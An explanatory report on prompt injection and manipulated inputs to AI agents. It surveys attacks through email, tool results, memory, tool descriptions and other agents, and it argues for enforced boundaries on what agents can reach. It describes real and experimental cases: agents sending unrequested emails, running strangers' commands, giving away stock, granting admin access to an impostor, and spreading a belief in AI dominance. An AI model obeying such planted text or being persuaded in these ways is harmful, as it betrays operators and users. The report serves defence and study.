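# Manipulated inputs to AI agents, and the case for boundaries around what agents can reach

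## How an AI agent turns text into actions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output triggers actions in other systems. On its own, a language model only produces text, by computing a likely continuation of the text it is given. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run when the model's output calls for it, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, sets its task and grants its permissions.

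Agents are useful because they act on what they read, but this also means that anyone who can write something an agent will read may be able to manipulate it. An operator can try to make the model harder to manipulate, and can also set boundaries, which are limits on what the agent can reach or do, enforced by software outside the model. How much to rely on each depends on how the agent turns text into actions.

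### One pass through the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company puts an agent in charge of its supplier mailbox. The operator has written standing instructions for the agent to answer questions from the accounts team, match invoices to purchase orders, and queue approved payments, and the agent has a tool for each job. An employee types a message asking whether a certain printing firm has sent its March invoice and whether the invoice matches the order.

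The software first assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the employee's question. It converts this text into tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens, and the software turns those back into text. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's programming agent, the result can be either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call.

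In the mailbox case, the model first outputs a request to search the mail for the printing firm's name. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a structured request, with the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary code carries out the operation. The code then appends the result, here the text of the firm's email, to the prompt and queries the model again. This time the model requests the purchase order, which the code also fetches and appends. On the next pass, the model outputs an answer for the employee, and the loop stops.

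The prompt keeps nearly all earlier text as the agent works. Bolin notes that in Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and when the user asks another question in the same conversation, the prompt still includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The context window is all the text available to the model when it produces its next step. An email that the agent fetched in the first minute therefore stays in the context window for every later step, until the conversation nears the model's maximum length and the software replaces the history with a shorter version. One question from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the model's supplier runs the tools, as Anthropic does for web search, several searches may finish before the operator's application receives anything.

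### Instructions and email in one sequence

In the mailbox case, the operator wrote the instructions in the context window, the employee wrote the question, and the printing firm, or somebody using its name, wrote the email. The email is untrusted content, a term for anything the agent reads that someone other than the operator or user could have written or altered. The model receives the instructions, question, and email as a single sequence of tokens.

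OpenAI's (2025) guide to "harmony", the prompt format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, prints whole prompts as one continuous string. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a short header gives the message's role. The system and developer roles carry the standing instructions, the user role carries the question, the assistant role carries the model's earlier output, and the tool role carries whatever a tool returned. The guide ranks the roles in that order for cases where instructions conflict, so the supplier's email, as a tool result, has the lowest priority. Anthropic's interface instead puts the tool result inside a message with the user role, in a block that labels it as a tool result.

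The model learns this ranking in training, and no program checks that it follows it. Under the "chain of command" in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level and tells the model to prioritise accordingly. OpenAI has also trained models on tasks where instructions of different trust levels conflict, and found that this made them more robust to attacks hidden in tool results. The training makes such attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Nothing inside a language model enforces the ranking the way an operating system enforces file permissions, which block a program's access to a file whatever the file contains or the program requests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings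 are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that how text sounded outweighed its role marker in models' internal representations of its role. The researchers wrapped ordinary passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a probe, a small classifier that estimated each token's role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only what the markers contributed. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under the tool marker, which is roughly the position of a command inside a fetched email. If the marker determined the role the model represented internally, the probe should have identified the text as "tool" almost every time. Instead, it gave "user" an average probability of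 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and "tool" an average of no more than 20 percent.

This carried over into behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent with a summarising task to exfiltrate a file, meaning to move private data to a place the attacker can read. They varied only the framing of the planted command. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70 percent of those where it registered most. The probe measurements come from four open-weight models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way. Still, the result fits well with the engineering picture, in which the marker and the style of a text are both evidence of where it came from, and an attacker controls the style.

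### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, was told to translate a passage into French but instead followed an instruction in the passage. In one version, it did so even though Goodside's prompt warned that the passage might try to trick it. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this weakness prompt injection and explained that it mattered because developers were already building products that combined their own instructions and a stranger's text in one string.

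Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. Early discussion mostly assumed this form, which limited concern because a person who subverts their own chat session often harms nobody else.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker need not be the person typing. The paper introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker places text in content that the agent fetches or receives, and an innocent user's request brings that text into the context window. The researchers demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools, and against test applications of their own. The text can sit in a web page (where it may be invisible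 to human visitors), a code repository or a file in a document store until the model retrieves it, or the attacker can send it by email. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and the comparison is apt once the model has tools. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they established that the attack works but did not measure how often it succeeds.

Research has since turned toward indirect injection. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, of which 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct. The practical difference for an operator is who can attempt an attack, since direct injection requires access to the agent, while indirect injection in the mailbox case requires only the company's email address.

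### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. In both SQL injection and prompt injection, a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted data into one string, and the system that receives the string acts on all of it.

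Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with an empty slot in it and passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for that slot. The database engine treats the text as a value, whatever it contains, and never as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that text in the input field could still take over the model. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to his post calling the idea extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the architecture language models then used.

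In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the fullest explanation of the failure in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so the remedy for SQL injection can enforce that difference. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token from the text so far. Separate input fields don't keep instructions and data apart, because the contents of both fields end up in the same sequence. On this view, detecting suspicious text, training the model to prefer real instructions and marking which parts are data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

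This argument applies to current models and doesn't prove that no one could build a model that separates instructions from data internally. The *Lifecycle* survey lists several research directions of that kind, including typed regions of the context window and blocks that the model can use as information but not follow as instructions. David C also hedges, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This hedge changes little for someone deploying an agent today. David C worries that an experienced web developer will recognise the pattern and assume that a patch exists. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few of those sites were protected, and it took a decade of breaches to improve the defaults. Language models are now spreading through software in much the same way, but there is no equivalent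 of the parameterised query to adopt later. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests an older comparison as the better guide. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the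 bills.

The customer had no right to access the billing file and never did so directly. The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the company and the customer, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong later when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated and sensible purpose. Adding checks afterwards did not help much. Each new rule about which files a program could open either broke legitimate programs or exposed others, and the rule eventually ran to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write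 to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file, and the compiler would have no way to reach the bills on the customer's behalf.

The supplier mailbox example works the same way. The agent holds the company's authority to queue payments, and a stranger's words are in its context window. If those words lead to a payment request, the payment system will receive a permitted request from an authorised agent. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to keep its two sources of authority apart, but a language model produces a request from the whole sequence at once, with no reliable record of whose words led to it. David C therefore calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that the designer's job is to limit the harm the confusion can do.

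### What an agent's intentions are

An attacker has changed an agent's intentions if the attack makes the agent's tool calls work toward a different goal. This use of "intentions" doesn't depend on whether a model has a mind. Hardy used similar language when writing about what a 1970s compiler "intends" when it writes its statistics. In the mailbox case, the agent's assigned goal is to answer the employee's question. If its requests start working toward a change in the supplier's bank details after the email arrives, its intentions have changed, even if the employee receives an answer that looks normal.

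Untrusted content often has a legitimate influence on what an agent does. For example, an email reporting a late delivery should affect the agent's next step. Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent when the operator or user has authorised the agent to let what it finds determine its actions, for example by following a configuration file. A rule that fetched text may never affect actions would protect the agent but prevent it from doing much of the work people want from it. The operator wants content to inform the steps toward the assigned goal without replacing that goal or widening the agent's permissions. Even within these limits, a convincing false invoice can lead the agent to make a harmful payment without changing its goal.

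### Jailbreaks, poisoned data and goals from training

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the safety limits that a model's maker has built in. Willison (2024) objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison's definition of prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The distinction is not always clear, and Ye and colleagues also count it as prompt injection when a chat user imitates the operator's messages. But the defences differ. A filter against dangerous content may stop a jailbreak and still pass a fraudulent payment request, because the request's wording isn't dangerous.

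An attacker can also poison the data a model learns from, which alters the model itself before any operator deploys it. Wang and colleagues group this with tampered retrieval databases as "supply-chain" injection, but the two pose different problems for an operator. A planted document in a retrieval database acts through the context window, just as an email does, and the operator can find and delete it. Clearing the context window does not fix a poisoned model.

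Training could also give a model a goal that neither its maker nor any attacker chose, and the model could pursue it with nothing suspicious in its context window. Screening emails would not help in that case, but a boundary on the agent's reach still would, because software that blocks payments to unknown accounts does so regardless of why the agent requested them.

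## The ways manipulated input changes what an agent does

A stranger's text can corrupt an agent's work in five ways. It can replace the agent's goal, falsify the facts the agent relies on, or persuade the agent over a conversation that its orders or circumstances have changed. The corruption can also persist in stored files after the conversation ends or spread to other agents. Real cases often combine several of these, but the distinctions matter because each leaves a different trace, and a check that finds one can miss the others.

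### A planted instruction replaces the goal

In the simplest case, an indirect prompt injection replaces the user's request with the attacker's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attack on the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. A language model that OpenAI had trained to search for weaknesses in the agent planted an email in a test inbox. When the user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction in it, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

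The manipulation was easy to notice in this case because the agent had not done the requested work and had done something nobody asked for. But a planted instruction can also add an action and leave the original job intact. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn where the file is only by reading the search result, which is outside text. If that result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an external address, and the agent complies, Alice still gets the report and the user may notice nothing.

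The paper distinguishes outside text that only fills in details of the authorised task, such as a file's location, from text that adds a recipient or an operation. An operator can therefore look for actions that the request does not account for, which appear in the log of tool calls but may not appear in the agent's final answer.

Researchers have studied this kind of corruption more than any other, and most public tests of prompt injection measure it. The resignation letter came from OpenAI's own testing, which used an attacker that, unlike outsiders, could read the agent's private reasoning. The test shows that a released product had the weakness, but not that any outsider had found it. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

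### The goal stays, but the facts are false

Suppose the accounts team asks the mailbox agent to pay the printing firm's March invoice. The agent finds the invoice, matches it to the order and queues the payment, but it takes the account number from an attacker's email. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between requests, points out that this attack needs no explicit instruction. The agent can follow the plan the user intended while the attacker supplies the account number.

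Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. Under their definition, planted content is an attack, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the submitted evidence. The buyer is entitled to submit evidence but not to set the amount, so the claim counts as an attack. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

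The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built 90 such cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains an open-source software project, and a marketplace's dispute service. The attacker always had an ordinary role there, such as vendor or buyer, and could write only where that role allowed. For each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied the falsehood. The planted text either named the attacker's preferred outcome directly or misstated the rules, the consequences of an action, the available options, the meaning of a figure, or the current state of affairs.

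Across five models with no added defence, the attacks succeeded in an average of 17 percent of attacked runs. Stating the desired outcome directly worked in 15 percent of runs. False claims about rules, options or the current state did better, at 19 to 21 percent, while false claims about consequences or the meaning of a figure did slightly worse. The test pushed these rates up by pairing every attack with a task that reached the targeted decision, which a real attacker could not arrange. It probably also pushed them down by telling the agent in every request which record should settle the matter, which real users often won't do.

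A more drastic attack falsifies where the data came from. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. The agent uses the address to judge how far to trust the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that text in the part an attacker controls (here, the body) could make a model misread the part the attacker doesn't control (the address), even though the tool had returned the correct record.

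The researchers demonstrated the consequences on released products. A planted product review could make three browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, buy something when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) were told to apply a fix from a project's maintainer, but ran a command from a stranger they mistook for the maintainer. The same agents could also be led to approve a malicious code change without reading it, because they took text in its description for the result of a review that had never happened. The researchers reported the problems to the vendors, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

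Choi and colleagues also ran 108 attacks of this sort on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, 49 percent succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent of 935 conventional attacks that planted an instruction. The gap probably exaggerates how much harder false data is to resist in principle. The planted instructions came from a benchmark that had been public since 2024, which gave developers time to train models against similar attacks, whereas the data attacks were new.

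In both studies, the manipulated agent acts on a value, such as an amount, a recipient or an author, that does not match the record it should have come from. Somebody has to check that record outside the agent, because the agent's own explanation will repeat the false value. The evidence comes from simulations and researchers' demonstrations on real products, not from observed attacks on organisations.

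### Persuasion over a conversation

An agent can also give way gradually as someone it is talking with makes false claims about who they are, what the rules are or what has happened. In the best-known public example, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius stocked a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, set its prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic ran the experiment with the start-up Andon Labs. Customers could place orders but had no authority over how the shop ran. In the first phase, employees still talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

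For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools and a second agent as its manager. The shop began to make money, but customers could still mislead Claudius. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee had been elected the company's chief executive. The experimenters had to restore the manager they had installed.

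The manager wasn't much of a safeguard. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be helpful caused many of the problems, because Claudius made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

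In late 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the same thing. Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent, Claudius, and tried to break it. One spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it announced a free-for-all. Another told it that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

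In a second version, with a newer model and the managing agent, the agents resisted manipulation for a while. Then a journalist produced forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended both the manager's authority and the shop's pursuit of profit. The agents discussed the papers, accepted them and gave everything away again.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary deployments. Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one its customers use, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its priorities as its context window filled up. The models are also old now. Andon Labs later let about 25 journalists at Fortune test a newer agent, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that invoked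 senior staff. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which the agent refused even without a letter, and one forged letter is a much weaker test than three weeks of sustained pressure.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried persuasion on agents with more dangerous permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and persistent files and could run commands on their own virtual machines. In one case, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner. The agent refused to comply in the channel where it had already treated the researcher as suspicious. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own stored files and gave the researcher administrative access.

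In another case, the same agent gave in to pressure that relied on guilt. It had published six researchers' names without asking them, and one of them justifiably complained, but then rejected every remedy as inadequate and asked for a larger one. The agent deleted records from its memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people, until its owner told it to stay. It refused to erase its memory file completely. Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed, including one in which agents recognised the manipulation. Their study is a collection of cases, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

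The sign that an agent has been persuaded is that it departs from the operator's standing instructions on the basis of a rule, role or event whose only source is the conversation. This is easy to spot when a shop starts giving away its stock, but a modest discount or a slightly wider permission could pass for good service.

### Why false facts and persuasion are hard to detect

Most detection looks for text that reads like a command or for an agent that has strayed from its task. False facts and persuasion can work without either sign. A wrong account number or a forged board minute looks like a real one, and an agent that relies on it still performs the task its user wanted.

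Choi and colleagues tested a classifier, a small model trained to recognise prompt injection, and it flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data attacks. They also tested a checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 data attacks through and sent 14 to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. The checker had little evidence of an attack because the actions did match the request.

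Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They tested a filter that removes suspicious passages before the agent reads them. It completely removed about 80 percent of the attacks that stated a desired outcome, but only 26 to 34 percent of those that misstated the current situation or the meaning of a figure. With the filter in place, attacks that stated a desired outcome succeeded in 2.4 percent of runs, while the two types of false claim succeeded in 12.1 and 9.5 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 resisted an attack, they nearly always cited the record the user had named, but they were least likely to mention manipulation when the text misdescribed the facts. An operator who relies on the agent to report manipulation will therefore get the fewest warnings about the attacks that filters also miss most often.

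A person who approves each action may not catch the manipulation either if they see only the agent's explanation. In the programming-agent demonstrations, each agent asked for approval before running the attacker's command and justified it by saying it came from the maintainer. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say what it was about to click.

Nobody has measured the detection of persuasion as carefully, but the impersonation case suggests that it helps to check identity against something the conversation can't change. In the original channel, the agent caught the impostor by checking a permanent account number. In the new channel, it relied on the displayed name and the tone of the messages. Its earlier suspicion did not carry over, so a filter that examined only the new conversation would have seen what looked like the owner giving orders.

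### Corruption that persists

Ending a conversation clears a malicious email from the context window, but many agents also have a memory, a store of notes kept from one session to the next. The memory system usually retrieves notes that seem relevant to a new request and places them in the context window. After the agent does its work, the system extracts new notes from what happened. These can include a stranger's text, which can return weeks later labelled as part of the agent's information about its user.

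*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email containing a false claim that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that stores the preference may also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

To test this, the researchers placed poisoned text in a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. They counted harmful behaviour only in later sessions, when the text could affect the agent only through its memory. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects varied widely. Refining the text against a particular memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2 to 31 percent.

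They also distinguish two ways the poison can survive. In persistence, the original note stays in the store. In propagation, the agent acts on the note and then records what it did, which creates new notes with the same content. After propagation, deleting the original note isn't enough to clean the store, because the new notes remain.

Assistants from the largest companies have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store fabricated memories about a user, and that protective wording in the prompt worked inconsistently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

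This kind of corruption has also turned up outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts to plant lasting preferences in AI assistants, among links that people had received by email. The attempts came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields that included health and finance. Typically, a website offered a button to summarise the page with an assistant, and the link behind it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reported behaviour in its own product. A stored memory that the user did not create is a sign of such an attempt, and most assistants let users inspect their stored memories.

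Manipulated text can also persist in the files of standing instructions that many agents load at the start of every session, and some agents can edit those files. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies this risk and cites a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign in which malicious add-ons altered the files that held agents' memories and personas. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that insert false records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. The sign of tampering in files like these is a change that nobody at the operator made.

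Attackers can also hide text in tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook. These descriptions are part of every prompt, so, as *SPA* notes, a malicious one can mislead an agent before it has used any tool. The text returns in each new session while the tool stays installed, even if the agent's memory is cleared. An operator can spot a later change by comparing the current description with the one it approved, but this will not help if the description was malicious from the start.

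Checking stored text for changes also fails when the text is a link. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to help write rules for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the page without changing the link. After new rules appeared on the page and the researcher prompted the agent to consult them, it removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

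### Spread from one agent to another

That agent also sent the link to other agents and explained the rules to them without being asked. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input through messages, shared files or a common memory. A message from a fellow agent may look more trustworthy than an email from a stranger, even when it only repeats the email. In the newsroom trial, Claudius passed the forged board papers to its manager, the agent meant to catch Claudius's mistakes.

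The spread of manipulated input between agents matters because the agents that strangers can reach are often not the ones with the most power. An agent that reads customer email may have no access to payments but be able to message an agent that does.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how readily an idea spreads through a group of agents. They use "mind virus" to mean a belief or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. Six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gave it a belief and a drive to spread it. That agent could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief by the end.

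Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread in every model tested, but harmful ones spread less well. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run where it took hold, the agents abandoned their programming work and started probing the environment they were running in.

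When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the spread usually stopped there. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible than busy ones, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited", but caution that these protections may work less well in larger and more capable groups.

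The researchers had already corrupted the first agent through its own instructions, so the experiment measures how a belief spreads from an agent that already holds it. It doesn't show how often a stranger's email could start that spread. The beliefs were also conspicuous. A false account number can spread without any agent promoting it, because an agent only has to copy it into a summary that another agent reads. A warning about contagious ideas might do little to stop that.

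To detect manipulation spreading between agents, an operator can look for an unexplained claim or goal that appears in several agents' messages and memories and has no source except another agent. Agents can sometimes detect manipulation for each other. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent identified a researcher's request to another agent as manipulation, and the two agreed on a safer policy. All of the evidence on how manipulation and resistance to it spread between agents comes from experiments and staged trials.

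## What has happened to organisations so far

Public reports about manipulated agents contain three kinds of evidence, which headlines often mix up. Some researchers show that a real product has a flaw, which the vendor usually then repairs. Others find text on live websites that somebody wrote to steer AI agents, which shows that people are attempting attacks but not that any agent has obeyed. Far less often, a company confirms that an attack cost money or gave an outsider control of something. Only this third kind of evidence shows that an organisation came to harm, and few public cases up to December 2026 include it.

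### Flaws that researchers found in products

The best-known flaw, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An attacker who sent an employee a single email could get Copilot to pass them internal data without the employee clicking on anything. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the data at risk included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for organisations. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several of Microsoft's existing safeguards in a row, including a classifier meant to catch prompt injection and a step that removed links.

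The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it in June, under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10, which measures how bad an attack would be, not whether one took place. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. EchoLeak was a "real-world" exploit, as Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it, only in the sense that the product was in use.

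Before EchoLeak, Willison had seen the same kind of data theft in a dozen products. In each, an assistant had access to private data, read text from outside, and could send data out.

Outside text can also reach an AI agent through system logs. Companies use the software Grafana to monitor their computer systems, and its AI assistant can read the logs those systems produce. In spring 2026, Noma Security showed that an outsider could get text into the logs and that the assistant would act on it. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, reports that the assistant sent financial metrics, infrastructure data and customer records to a server under the attacker's control. Grafana has since patched the flaw. An operator who had listed only inboxes and web pages as sources of untrusted content would have missed the logs.

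Freestone names a similar finding, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to run AI agents for customer relations. These systems are hard to protect because they must read what strangers write and also hold the customer records.

At the digital bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, the outside text was the description attached to a bank transfer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they sent a target €0.02. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and published the case to show its work, but the account is plausible. It also suggests that an agent can be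 dangerous without powerful tools. The assistant didn't need to move any money, because the customer would do the damage after trusting it.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Manifold found that any other extension in the same browser could start one of the agent's nine built-in tasks, because the agent did not check whether a click had come from the user. The tasks could make the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let the agent act without asking, because the agent would then read the data silently.

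In Manifold's attack, the model receives what looks like a real request from its user and carries it out. The attack uses no hostile text, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would also carry out the request. The weakness is in the ordinary software around the model, which an operator has to examine separately.

These cases show that large vendors have released products with serious flaws, and that several safeguards together can fail. They can't be used to estimate what share of products are vulnerable, because researchers choose their targets, keep trying until something works and rarely publish failed attempts.

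### Planted text on the public web

The fullest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found 27,860 matches. On review, they accepted 12,075 of these as real instructions to machines. The rest included tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The real instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

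Searches of two other services, which index computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. More than half of these tried to make an AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 tried to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a telltale word. Some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a favourable review. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 asked for private data. (Some instructions belong to more than one group.)

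In the Common Crawl part of the sample, the sites' own operators had placed 81 percent of the instructions. The typical author therefore seems to be a site owner annoyed at automated scraping rather than a criminal seeking company secrets. Microsoft similarly found legitimate businesses trying to promote themselves by planting preferences in assistants' memories. Khodayari and colleagues found that the rare instructions that sought data mainly targeted customer-support agents. These instructions deserve more attention than their number suggests, because such agents often have access to customer data and internal systems.

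Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. In April 2026 it reported finding pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to win search traffic, and attempts to keep AI systems away. It also found a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site authors. Attackers did not seem to be using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

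Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several thousand. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. That forecast is reasonable, but the 32 percent figure alone is weak evidence for it.

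Security companies have concentrated on individual cases. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases found in data from its security products. In four, attackers tried to make an agent buy a subscription, make a donation, buy running shoes or transfer $5,000. In others, they tried to delete a database, promote a fake betting site, get a job candidate through automated screening or produce glowing reviews of a spa. Unit 42 also described a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve it. The page was a serious effort by a scammer, and it is the best evidence in any of these reports that criminals have taken up the technique.

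Unit 42 rated each case by what the writer of the text wanted, because it had little information about which attempts worked. This led to some odd results, such as a "critical" rating for a notice, at the foot of a personal website, that asked for a company's contact details.

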